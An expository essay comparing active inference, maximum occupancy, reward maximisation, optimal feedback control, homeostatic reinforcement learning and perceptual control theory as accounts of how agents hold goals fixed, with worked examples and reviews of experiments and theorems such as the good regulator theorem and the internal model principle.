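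Treating planning as inference can also make an agent too optimistic. If an agent assumes it will reach its goal and infers what it must have done to get there, it may also assume that chance events went its way. For example, a gambler who assumes they are rich might infer that they bought a lottery ticket. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) proves that planning with expected free energy requires both a correction for this optimism and the terms that produce curiosity. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions that lacked either the correction or those terms.

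But curiosity doesn't always help. In one test in the earlier paper, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 89% of the time with the epistemic priors, and equally often with only a correction for optimism. The key and door came into view as the agent moved, so it didn't need to seek out information.

### One food source or two

An agent can also explore without seeking information. According to the maximum occupancy principle, agents act to keep the greatest variety of future actions and states open. They have no preferred observations, but they avoid death because it would leave them no options.

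In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) compared the two approaches in a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. Each source emptied and refilled at random, and the agent could see whether it held food only by standing on it. Every step used one unit of energy, and a meal restored 15. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. The researchers calculated its scores in advance for every combination of position, energy and rounded belief, so it didn't have to search through possible futures at each step.

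The active inference agent mostly stayed around one food source. At a precision where it lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent and chose its actions about as randomly, it crossed between the sources 3.8 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.3 for the other agent. Raising its precision from 0.5 to 10 made it live longer but explore less. At 0.5, its visits were as varied as if it had divided its time evenly among about 15 squares, and at 10, among only two.

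Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that a food source offers both energy and information, and that nothing else in this small world is uncertain. They expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in a richer world.

The design of the observations probably matters too. Away from a food source, the agent receives a random signal about it, which adds ambiguity to the score. In the box example, when an observation teaches the agent nothing, its unpredictability offsets its ambiguity. But here the risk term covers only position and energy, so the random signals count against every square between the two sources. A blank signal would be just as uninformative but would add no ambiguity. The agent may therefore be staying where observations are clear rather than going where it would learn most.

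Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that active inference and maximum occupancy are versions of a single principle, in which agents keep their options open within limits. In active inference, the agent's preferences set the limit that keeps it alive, whereas in maximum occupancy the limit exists because death ends all choice. In the grid, both agents chose their actions less randomly as their energy ran down. The maximum occupancy agent headed more directly for food when its energy was at 15 or below, even though it had no prior preference for being fed.

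## Reward maximisation: variable means as the best policy

An agent that maximises reward can also vary its means as circumstances change, and a fixed policy is enough for this. When a perturbation puts the agent in a different state, the same policy specifies a different action.

### Following a policy and recomputing one

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the agent has the standard objective of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected value of

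R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

Here R(t) is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose reaching Juliet is worth 1 to Romeo, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and he is standing at the wall, six steps from her through an open gate. The reward comes on the sixth step, so his position is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A position one step closer to the gate is worth 0.66, even if it is further from Juliet in a straight line. The best policy therefore leads him away from her at first, and no higher system has to reset his goal.

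A motor that is too weak to lift a pendulum directly can still swing it upright. If the motor always pushes upwards, the pendulum stalls where gravity balances the push. The best policy swings it the other way first to build up speed. The cost depends on the pendulum's height and the motor's effort, and has no term for swinging back. The backward swing comes from working out the later consequences of each action.

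A planner works out its actions from a model of the world and can do so again when the model changes. If Romeo finds the gate locked and using the next one makes the journey ten steps long, the value of his position falls to 0.39, but going to the second gate is still his best action. An agent with a trained policy uses responses stored from earlier trials. If it met locked gates in training, it may turn to the second gate just as readily, but otherwise it may keep pushing at the first. It may also have learned a goal that merely coincided with the reward during training, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

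A policy is best only for the conditions that shaped it, and people's reaching movements can fail outside their usual conditions too. If an experimenter moves the target late in a reach, people correct for only part of the change. A controller optimised for stationary targets would do the same, because it responds less to position errors near the end of the movement in order to stop smoothly.

### How the cost of effort sets the gain

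Suppose a car is *x* metres from the middle of its lane and the driver can move it by *u* metres. Being off centre and steering both have costs, which are negative rewards:

cost = q(x + u)² + ru²

Here *q* is the price of error and *r* is the price of effort, not a reference value. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, so 2q(x + u) + 2ru = 0, and

u = −qx / (q + r).

If *q* is 30 and *r* is 1, the driver cancels 30/31 of the displacement, the same fraction as a feedback loop with a gain of 30. For a displacement of one metre, the penalty is 0.97, compared with 1 for cancelling all of it and 30 for doing nothing.

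In general, the rule matches a loop gain of q/r. Powers treated gain as a property of the system to be measured, but here it depends on the penalty for effort. If the penalty for steering triples, the best gain falls from 30 to 10. A loop with a fixed gain would keep correcting as strongly as before, so an experimenter could tell the two apart by raising the penalty. The test would have to be quick, because Powers's reorganisation might eventually lower the gain as well.

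The driver in this example looks once and acts once, so if the steering has half its usual effect, 52% of the displacement remains. The same fault halves the gain of a feedback loop to 15, which leaves only 6%. To do as well as the loop, the reward-maximiser has to keep looking and applying its rule.

### Correcting only what matters

Optimal feedback control is the theory that the nervous system estimates the body's state from delayed and noisy sensory signals, acts to minimise the expected cost of the rest of the movement, and repeats the process as new information arrives. The simulations in Todorov and Jordan's *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) use the same kind of quadratic cost as the driver's, summed over many steps.

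*A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* explains why a reward-maximising controller should correct a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Suppose two fingers have to press with a total force of 10 newtons, and usually contribute 5 each. If one drifts up to 6 and the other down to 4, the total is still right, so the best response is to do nothing. A correction would take effort and could make the total less accurate, because muscle noise grows with the size of the command. If the noise is a tenth of each correction, moving both fingers back to 5 would add a random error of about 0.14 newtons to the total.

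Suppose the fingers press with 7 and 5 newtons, so the total is 2 newtons too high. If *e* is the error in the total, the best correction for each finger is −qe/(2q + r). With the same q and r as before, each finger eases off by 0.98 newtons, to 6.02 and 4.02. The total is now almost right, but the two forces still differ by 2 newtons. Over many attempts, the total should therefore vary little while the individual forces vary a lot, in opposite directions.

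Todorov and Jordan generalise this by calling a deviation redundant if it doesn't change the agent's expected future cost. They show that for a broad class of tasks, the best controller leaves small redundant deviations alone and *amplifies* deviations that lower the expected cost. If a gust pushes a runner towards the finishing line, the best policy uses the push, whereas a control loop that held the runner to a planned position would resist it. Following a fixed path usually worsens performance on the task, because the controller spends effort on details that don't matter.

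The predicted pattern is common. When people aim a laser pistol, their arm posture varies much more in ways that preserve the aim than in ways that spoil it. In Todorov and Jordan's simulations of a hand passing through a series of targets, the path varied least at the targets, and making one target smaller reduced the variation there. They report that people's movements in an experiment closely matched this prediction.

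Perturbations test the principle more directly. *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* compares the principle to steering a boat, where a gust calls for a stronger correction in a narrow channel than on the open sea. It cites experiments that pushed people's limbs during movement as direct support.

Results from studies of finger forces are less clear-cut. In *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, 15 people pressed with one finger of each hand to match a total of 4, 8, 12 or 16 newtons. They earned points only for accuracy, but a model that minimised only variability did not predict how they shared the force between the fingers. They were probably minimising effort as well. In *Effect of Kinetic Degrees of Freedom on Multi-Finger Synergies and Task Performance*, people stabilised the total force, as expected, but they also stabilised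 the turning effect of their fingers, which the task did not constrain.

Other experiments count against a strict version of the principle. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013), in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, studied how forces changed over time as people held an object with three fingers, and concluded that people actively control even the combinations of force that don't affect the task. This would make sense if each finger had its own lower-level loop, as in Powers's hierarchy. Osu, Morishige and colleagues (2015), in *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, had people repeatedly reach through several points. With practice, their hands settled into a stereotyped path, and the variation did not always shrink where the task required it to.

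The pattern of variation can also arise without selective correction. In *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, a simulated arm pointing at a line varied more along the line than across it, although it used no sensory feedback during the movement. It did this by tensing opposing muscles in advance to stiffen the arm. Responses to unexpected pushes are therefore better evidence of selective correction than variability alone. People seem to favour the corrections that matter most, but they don't ignore other errors.

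### Ageing and a noisier loop

Noise should change the best policy as well as the results. Suppose the driver's corrections contain random errors with a standard deviation of 20% of their size. This adds 30 × 0.04u², or 1.2u², to the expected cost, which is equivalent to raising the weight on effort from 1 to 2.2. The best gain therefore falls from 30 to about 14. The driver should also correct more cautiously when the senses are noisy, because some of the apparent error isn't real. Averaging over a longer time helps to separate real error from noise.

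Sherback, Valero-Cuevas and D'Andrea (2010), in *Slower Visuomotor Corrections with Unchanged Latency are Consistent with Optimal Adaptation*, asked whether this could explain why people slow down with age. Twelve young adults and twelve people aged 65 to 92 used a modified mouse to keep a cursor in the middle of a screen. The cursor's speed was the sum of the mouse's position and a hidden disturbance, so without correction the cursor would wander off the screen in about ten seconds.

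The older people began their corrections as promptly as the younger people, after an average of 263 milliseconds compared with 267. But their corrections progressed more slowly, and the older people were less accurate for the same amount of hand movement.

The researchers modelled each person as a controller that minimised a weighted sum of squared tracking error and squared hand speed, given a delay and internal noise. Increasing the noise in the young adults' models slowed the corrections but did not delay their start. This change could reproduce the behaviour of nine of the 12 older people. A more flexible method, which could fit non-optimal linear models, did barely better.

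The study counts any departure from optimal behaviour as noise, so finding more noise in the older group partly restates that they performed worse. The model also cannot separate noise that grows with movement from reluctance to move, because both penalise effort. However, reluctance alone would not explain the results. Some of the young adults moved less and accepted larger errors, which showed a trade-off between effort and accuracy. If the older people had simply been less willing to move, they would have fallen elsewhere on the same trade-off, but most of them did worse than it allowed.

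The model fit two of the young adults and two or three of the older people poorly, though it fit the two young adults well when they repeated the task months later. A feedback loop with an adjustable gain and delay might describe much of the same data, but the optimal-control account also explains why the gain should fall as noise rises.

### Reward as movement towards a reference value

In the driving example, the costs were given. Designers of artificial agents can choose the reward, but a theory of animals has to explain where it comes from. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) propose that reward comes from the body's needs. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its reference values, and reward as any reduction in that drive.

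The theory leaves the exact measure of distance open. One version that fits their requirements is

D = √(a⁴ + b⁴),

where *a* and *b* are the errors in two bodily variables. If temperature is the only one in error, the drive is the square of its error. With a reference value of 37°C, warming from 35 to 36 reduces the drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. Warming from 36 to 37 earns 1, and going on to 38 loses 1. The agent therefore has a reason to stop, unlike one whose reward can grow without limit.

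One need can also reduce the reward from satisfying another. Reducing hunger from 2 to 1 again gives a reward of 3 if the animal isn't thirsty, but only 0.8 if it has a thirst of 3. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of this competition, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the reference values over time. Let D₀ be the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives at later steps. The total discounted reward is

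(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it maximises its reward by minimising the discounted sum of later drives.

This works only if γ is less than 1. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel out, and a dangerous fever would not reduce the total reward as long as the temperature eventually came back down. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. But their argument depends on defining reward as a *change* in drive. An agent penalised at every step for the size of its drive would have a reason to avoid the fever even without discounting.

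Because the agent considers later consequences, it can act before an error occurs. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, and a simulated agent learned the same response. A loop that reacted only to present temperature could not warm the body in advance, but it also would not have overheated it on the ninth day.

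The agent may also accept a larger error now in return for smaller ones later. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) give the example of a fever in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. A fever moves body temperature away from its usual value but helps the immune system recover. They also point out that an animal may be able to predict its own hunger without knowing where to find food. It could then plan with a model of its body while learning about the outside world by trial and error.

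The animal learns from its own estimate of the benefit. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. Water by either route eventually stopped them from seeking more. To explain this, the theory assumes that animals judge how much a drink will help from its taste and other sensations in the mouth. The reward therefore depends on a perception, as Powers would have expected.

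Moreno-Bote (2026) reformulates homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state, as the control of a hidden Markov model. The model's hidden state changes step by step and produces the agent's observations. In active inference, the agent also aims for desired observations, but minimising variational free energy only raises a lower bound on their probability. Moreno-Bote shows that choosing the policy that maximises the probability itself gives a better solution.

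To see how the two could differ, suppose one plan has a 60% chance of producing the desired observations and another has a 50% chance. If the calculated lower limits on those chances are 40% and 45% respectively, an agent that chooses by the limits picks the worse plan. Maximising the probability directly is also a form of reward maximisation, with a reward of 1 if the desired observations occur and 0 if they don't.

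### Can a cost function explain anything?

Critics can object that any behaviour is optimal under some cost function. If the function penalises everything except what the agent did, then what the agent did was the best possible behaviour. Even James's iron filings do well if all that counts is getting closer to the magnet at each moment.

Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing what a model maximises. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes models of arm movement that maximise the smoothness of the hand's path, others that maximise the smoothness of the forces at the joints, and others based on noise. *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* (Latash, 2012) discusses a method that infers a cost function from people's movements. Keramati and Gutkin explain why animals overeat tasty food by adding a bonus for tastiness, which makes the simulated animal settle above its reference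 value. Studies of the brain's reward system give the bonus some support, but a modeller could add a similar bonus to explain any excess.

The objection applies equally to a reference value or a prior preference that someone chooses after seeing the behaviour. The remedy is to fix the goal first and then predict something new. Sometimes the task instructions supply the goal. When researchers ask people to jump as high as possible, they can use height as the reward, and models that do so predict the movements well. Todorov and Jordan's smaller target is a similar test, because the change in the task determines where the variation should shrink.

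Keramati and Gutkin also list predictions that could prove their theory wrong. A reward should lose value if it is big enough to take the animal far past its reference value. An animal offered two outcomes, one that reduces its drive and one that increases it, should take the drive-reducing one first. They also predict a brief burst of lever-pressing when each press suddenly delivers an eighth as much food. The simple feedback model they compare with their theory predicts no burst, but that model acts only when the animal falls below its reference value. A loop that corrected errors in both directions might produce a burst too.

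Their prediction about learned anticipation is more telling. If a sound regularly comes before cold, an animal should be able to learn to press a lever for warmth when it hears the sound. It would press while its temperature was still normal, when a loop that controlled only the animal's current temperature would have no error to correct.

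## Whether the three accounts are the same theory

If an animal did learn to press a lever for warmth before it got cold, a defender of perceptual control theory could add a higher loop that controls some sign of approaching cold. If defenders of each theory can extend it in this way to explain what the others explain, perhaps the theories differ only in vocabulary.

*Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control*, a 2019 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, calls perceptual control theory and active inference "fundamentally the same paradigm" and provides a glossary. It translates active inference's "prediction" as reference value, and "prediction error", "surprise" and "free energy" as deviation from that value. For example, the drug olanzapine can make people ravenously hungry. In active inference terms, it makes them predict that they will eat more, so going without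 food surprises them more. In Powers's terms, it raises their reference value for food. Alexander finds Powers's version clearer, since nobody who steps outside in Antarctica predicts, in the ordinary sense, that they will be warm.

The glossary works well for goals but not for beliefs. When the person who woke up feeling hot raised their estimate of having a fever from 10% to 31%, they reduced their free energy without acting or using a reference value. Precision has no entry in the glossary either. A temperature two degrees too low is the same deviation however reliable the thermometer is, but it adds more free energy if the thermometer is precise. Alexander acknowledged that perceptual control theory couldn't match the mathematics of active inference, and was unsure whether Powers's account of belief was the same as active inference's.

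Even a partial translation between the theories might be exact for the parts it covers. Several researchers have checked whether it is by trying to derive one theory's equations from another's.

### Deriving a feedback controller

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, started with the most common type of industrial controller. PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative, after the three responses that the controller adds together:

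output = k₁ × (present error) + k₂ × (past errors added up) + k₃ × (how fast the error is changing)

Suppose a car with cruise control meets a steady headwind that takes 10 extra units of throttle to overcome. With only the proportional part, and k₁ set to 2 units of throttle per km/h of error, the car would stay 5 km/h too slow for as long as the wind blew. The integral part, which works like Kennaway's heater, removes this error. The derivative part eases off the throttle when the speed is recovering quickly, which reduces overshooting.

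In the derivation from active inference, the agent senses its speed, its acceleration and how fast the acceleration is changing, and has a target for each. To reduce free energy, it changes its output at a rate equal to the sum of the three errors, each weighted by the precision of that sense. Adding up these changes over time gives the PID formula, where k₂ is the precision of the speed reading, k₁ is the precision of the acceleration reading, and k₃ is the precision of the third reading. The person who shivered until they reached 37°C was using only the integral part. Their gain was PS/(P + S), which is very close to the sensory precision, S, when the prior precision, P, is much larger than S.

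The derivation assumes that the agent's model is linear, with smooth Gaussian noise, and that the agent has no doubt about its target. The agent must expect the world to return to the target almost instantly, and trust this expectation far more than its senses. It must also assume that each unit of output changes its speed, its acceleration and the third quantity by the same amount, which isn't true of any car. Baltieri and Buckley accept this because a controller can work well with a crude model.

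These assumptions hold the agent's belief at the target almost regardless of what it senses. If the target is 10 km/h and a gust slows the car to 8, the agent still believes it is travelling at about 10, and the difference of 2 km/h makes it open the throttle further. Active inference therefore becomes PID control when evidence has almost stopped changing the agent's beliefs, which makes PID control a special case of active inference.

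The more general theory also suggested ways to improve the controller. In Baltieri and Buckley's simulations, the car returned to its target speed after a wind that its model didn't include. One set of precisions determined how fast it countered the wind and another how fast it adopted a new target, so a designer could adjust the two responses separately. When 20 simulated cars tuned their own sensory precisions, they recovered from a gust with less total error but became more sensitive to noise in their readings.

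To reach Powers's basic loop, Parr and colleagues require the sensed quantity to settle almost immediately at a level that depends on the present action. The terms for rates of change then drop out, leaving a simple error that the action corrects. Parr and colleagues consider the theories largely compatible, though they note that others disagree. They also point out that Powers defines a perception as a signal computed from the senses, while active inference defines it as a belief that combines sensory input with prior expectations.

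### How optimal control differs

The match with optimal control is looser. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control is a standard method for steering a system when the controller can't measure its state exactly. A Kalman filter estimates the most likely state from noisy readings and a copy of the controller's commands. A regulator then acts in proportion to the distance between that estimate and the target, using a quadratic cost function like the driver's.

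Engineers can design the two parts separately, because the best action is the same as it would be if the estimate were certain to be correct. This holds only if the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, and the noise is Gaussian and unrelated from one moment to the next. The designer must also know how large the noise is, and the controller must have access to every input to the system, including outside forces.

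*On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2020) compares this method with active inference on the same kind of linear system. The Kalman filter is designed to produce an unbiased estimate, while active inference is designed to bias the estimate towards the desired state. The Kalman filter also requires a copy of the commands. Active inference works without this copy and instead accumulates the error, like the integral term of a PID controller.

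This difference should show up in behaviour. In a steady crosswind that neither model included, the standard optimal controller would end up slightly off course, whereas the active inference controller would return to the middle of the lane. But an engineer could correct the optimal controller by adding the wind to the hidden states it estimates.

Another way to tell the two apart would be to make steering more tiring. This version of active inference uses the precision of the senses in place of a penalty on effort, so the extra effort should not make its controller correct less.

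The optimal controller also calculates the best gains for both its parts, whereas active inference programs usually rely on a learning rate the programmer chooses. Baltieri and Buckley doubt the common claim that active inference generalises the Kalman filter. In one published comparison, active inference estimated hidden states better than the Kalman filter when the noise was correlated over time, but only the active inference program had extra variables for tracking such noise. A Kalman filter with similar additions could do equally well.

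### When active inference maximises reward

Reinforcement learning has its own version of action as inference, called control as inference. The agent's model includes an imaginary signal that each step was optimal. The signal's probability is e^R, where R is the reward for that step, so a reward of 0 makes the signal certain and a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 37%. The agent assumes the signal will appear at every step, then infers which actions would make this likely.

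*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the main difference to where each method puts the goal. Control as inference puts it in the extra signal, so the rest of the model can describe the world accurately. Active inference builds the goal into the observations the agent expects.

Where the goal is placed in the model changes what the agent does. When the goal is among the expected observations, the score includes a bonus for information gain. Under control as inference, the agent has no such bonus and explores only by making its actions more random. It does favour states that produce clear observations, so it may end up somewhere informative, but learning something there does not raise its score.

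Millidge, Seth and colleagues made the two methods match exactly by moving the agent's preferences into the likelihood, the part of the model that links hidden states to observations. The resulting active inference agent has the same objective as a control-as-inference agent that can see every state directly. But because the likelihood now represents the agent's preferences, it can no longer represent how observations relate to hidden states, and the agent loses its bonus for gaining information.

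*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) works out when active inference maximises reward. It converts rewards into preferences by making the preferred probability of each state proportional to e^(βR), where R is the state's reward and β is how strongly the agent prefers reward. If there are two states, with rewards of 1 and 0, the preferred probability of the better state is 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 5. As β increases without limit, the agent prefers only the most rewarding states, and it chooses as a reward-maximiser would.

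The proof assumes that the agent already knows the rewards and how its actions change the world, and that the task has a fixed number of steps. Even then, the standard method of scoring fixed sequences of actions is guaranteed to be optimal only for one-step tasks. Longer tasks require sophisticated inference, which here amounts to working backwards from the last decision, as a reward-maximising planner can do. The results also cover tasks with hidden states. If several actions earn equal reward, the active inference agent picks the one that leaves its future states most varied, while a reward-maximiser could pick any of them.

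### Coffee seven times in ten

When β is limited, the two theories can disagree about a simple choice. Suppose someone's preferred probabilities are 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea. They can order either drink, or let the café choose at random with those probabilities. Since there is no ambiguity about which drink they have, expected free energy equals the risk, which is the average of −ln P(o) minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, where P(o) is the preferred probability of outcome o.

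| Plan | Average of −ln P(o) | Entropy | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Random, 70% coffee | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Always tea | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

The active inference agent lets the café choose, because the random plan matches its preferences exactly. An agent that maximises the average log preference uses only the first column of figures, so it always orders coffee.

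The disagreement is substantive. No rewards for coffee and tea could make a reward-maximiser prefer the random plan to both of the others, because the random plan's expected reward is an average of the two rewards and cannot exceed the larger one. To produce that preference, the reward would have to depend on the agent's own predictions, as in the proposal to treat expected free energy as a utility over beliefs. If the preferences were ten times as strong, making the preferred probability of coffee 99.98%, always having coffee would score almost 0 and the random plan 1.93. The disagreement disappears as the preferences approach the limit in the proof.

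The agent prefers the random plan because it is unpredictable, not because it offers variety. Over ten days, always having coffee scores 3.6, while a fixed rota of seven coffees and three teas does worse, at 6.1, because on each tea day the agent is certain to get the drink it likes less. Only the random plan brings the score down to 0. This is a strange account of liking coffee more than tea, and a higher β would better describe someone who simply prefers coffee.

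Perceptual control theory suggests a third pattern, in which a person might control the share of coffee among their recent drinks, with a reference value of 70%. They would be content with the rota, and if the café ran out of tea for a week, they would drink extra tea afterwards to restore the balance. The active inference agent would return to its random choices without making up for the missing tea, and the reward-maximiser would order coffee every time.

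A modeller could remove these differences by giving all three agents a goal for the share of coffee. Baltieri and Buckley cite a theorem that lets a modeller rewrite any criterion of optimal behaviour as a prior. As with cost functions, the theories make different predictions only once a modeller commits to a particular goal and way of representing it.

### Two simulated bacteria

*PCT vs. FEP* (2025) presents rival models of a bacterium swimming towards food. FEP stands for the free energy principle. The first model copies, line by line, the one Marken and Powers published in 1989. In it, the bacterium moves at a constant speed and perceives how directly it is heading towards the target. The difference between this perception and a reference value builds up like a chemical inside the cell, and when the total passes a threshold, the bacterium tumbles.

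The active inference bacterium received the same perceptual signal, sorted into three bands. Its generative model had three hidden states (near, middle and far) and two actions (approach and tumble). It preferred observations in the band that corresponded to heading towards the target.

The researchers tested 2,880 variants of each model. In the control model, they varied the threshold for tumbling, the reference value and the strength of the response to error. In the active inference model, they varied how sharply observations indicated hidden states, how uncertain the bacterium was about the effect of approaching, and how strong its preference was. A variant succeeded if it reached the target in under 5,000 steps. By this measure, 96% of the control variants and 96.1% of the active inference variants succeeded.

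The researchers chose the parameter ranges to make the success rates roughly equal, so the near tie doesn't mean that the theories are equally good. They also measured the average distance from the target and the amount of food collected, but attributed the variation in these results to those ranges.

The task was also too easy to reveal a difference between the theories. The target and the starting position were always the same, and there were no currents or other disturbances. The simulated bacteria swam in straight lines, whereas real bacteria drift off course as they swim. Both models received the bacterium's direction relative to the target, which a real bacterium has to infer from changes in concentration.

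The active inference model was not a good example of its theory either. It treated heading towards the target as evidence of being near it, so a distant bacterium pointing in the right direction would infer that it was close. This did little harm, because the bacterium only had to keep going when its direction was good and tumble when it was bad. The control model followed much the same rule without any beliefs. The researchers reasonably judged the control model the simpler explanation in this case, but said that more complex tasks might favour active inference.

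*PCT vs. FEP* also compares the theories using category theory, the mathematics of how structures map onto each other. It draws each agent as a diagram of quantities and operations, then maps the active inference diagram onto the control diagram. The paper likens these diagrams to pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, so the mapping is a sketch rather than a proof.

They concluded that perceptual control theory is formally a subset of the free energy framework. However, their mapping turns both the agent's preferences and its beliefs about hidden states, which active inference keeps separate, into the reference value. It also turns minimising variational free energy into an operation that changes nothing. Someone lost in the snow who believes their temperature is 35°C and wants it to be 37°C would have a single number for both. The mapping shows how to simplify an active inference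 agent into a control system, but not that the two are equivalent.

### Could the free energy principle be wrong?

In *Perceptual Control Theory and the Free Energy Principle* (2025), Kennaway, whose simulations showed how control can hide a correlation, compares the two theories. *PCT vs. FEP* agrees with Kennaway that they differ widely in philosophy because they have contrasting views of knowledge. It adds that a control model has to identify the physical variable the organism controls and the mechanism that controls it. A model based on the free energy principle only has to predict the organism's behaviour, and its equations need not correspond to any physical parts.

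The philosopher Mel Andrews defends the principle on these grounds in *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021). *PCT vs. FEP* explains that Andrews regards it as a structure for building models, which becomes useful only when a researcher interprets it for a particular system. No experiment could refute it, any more than one could refute calculus. On this view, a model's success does not show that the organism itself contains the model's beliefs.

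Critics have accused the principle's supporters of this mistake, confusing the map with the territory. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), which Friston co-wrote, treats the accusation itself as a fallacy. Andrews's defence protects the principle from refutation, but if the principle makes no claim about what is inside an organism, it cannot by itself explain why the organism acts as it does.

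Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, makes this point in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. Byrnes objects to the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. Byrnes has no objection to the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus process sensory signals by approximate Bayesian inference, even if the calculations include a term called variational free energy. That hypothesis could turn out to be false. Byrnes had also so far found every specific claim about the brain's algorithms easier to discuss without the principle.

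*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers with an experiment called DishBrain. The experimenters grew human or rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simulated game of Pong. They designed the set-up using ideas from active inference, and reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, which they didn't see in the control conditions.

This is a good reply to the charge that the principle is useless, since the principle helped someone think of an experiment. But it doesn't show that the principle can be wrong, because if the neurons had failed to learn, the experimenters could have given up their hypothesis about neurons and kept the principle. The result also doesn't rule out other explanations of the learning, such as those based on feedback control or reward.

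A general claim that organisms control their perceptions is hard to refute too, because someone whose guess about the controlled variable fails can always try another. But a specific control model also includes claims about what is inside the system. A reader commenting on Alexander's post points out that one might use free-energy equations to predict when a thermostat will light the furnace without learning whether it contains a thermocouple or a bimetallic strip. The same is true of the basic loop equations, but they do imply that something in the thermostat represents the reference value and something compares it with the temperature. An engineer could open the case and look for both.

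## Whether holding a goal fixed requires a model of the world

Perceptual control theory and active inference disagree most about whether an agent needs a model of the world to hold a goal fixed. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting the weather, and perceptual control theory treats this as the normal case. In Powers's experiments, volunteers cancelled disturbances that they could neither see nor predict. In active inference, by contrast, every agent has a generative model.

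Several theorems seem to show that a model is necessary, but "model" means different things in different theorems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to learned simulators and video generators, and that one could say even a policy implicitly contains a model. If so, a thermostat's rule for when to heat would count as a model, and there would be little disagreement left about whether holding a goal fixed requires one.

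### The good regulator theorem

The best-known proof that regulation requires a model is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Suppose a gardener tries to keep a greenhouse at a steady temperature through cold, mild and hot days by heating it, leaving it alone or opening the vents. Success in the theorem means low entropy in the results, so the best gardener is the one whose greenhouse temperature varies least.

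The gardener might heat on some mild days but not others, and get different temperatures as a result. The temperature would then vary less if the gardener always chose the action that led to the more common temperature. The best gardener therefore gets only one temperature on each kind of day. The simplest of the best gardeners also takes only one action on each kind of day, such as heating when it is cold and opening the vents when it is hot. This list of actions is the "model" in the theorem.

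The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a needlessly complicated regulator could do just as well without being a model in this sense. The list of actions also doesn't predict anything, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it could even prescribe the same action in every state. By this measure, a greenhouse that stayed at 50°C would be perfectly regulated, although the plants would die.

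Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain has to learn by forming models of its environment. But a brain that learned only what to do in each situation would also satisfy their theorem.

### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed in the 1970s, is more demanding. It applies to controllers that completely remove the effect of a class of disturbances, even when parts of the system change slightly. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, explains that error feedback alone can shrink the error only through high loop gain. To bring the error to exactly zero, the controller must also contain a component that can generate the same class of signals as the disturbances.

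The integral part, or integrator, of a cruise control is a simple case. In a steady headwind, it keeps supplying the extra throttle after the speed error is gone. Since it can hold any constant value, it is a model of constant disturbances, although it contains no information about wind.

A single integrator can't fully cancel a disturbance that keeps growing, which is why the shivering person stayed slightly too cold in a draught that kept getting stronger. A second integrator, which adds up the first one's total, would let the shivering keep increasing at the right rate with no error. To cancel a regular wave completely, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

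A controller can cancel a constant disturbance of any size with an integrator, but to cancel an oscillating one it needs an oscillator with the same frequency as the disturbance. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, consider an exact match unrealistic. They suggest that animals and machines might control the timing of discrete events, such as the moment a pendulum passes its lowest point, instead of every detail of a movement. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a theory of how to do this.

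The proof also depends on strong assumptions, which Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues set out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). The controller must not affect the source of the disturbances. The system must eventually reach its target states and stay there, and from then on the controller must run without depending on input from the thing it controls. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 21°C in changeable weather breaks this last condition, because it has to keep reacting to the room's temperature. The proof also assumes that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of everything else, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify.

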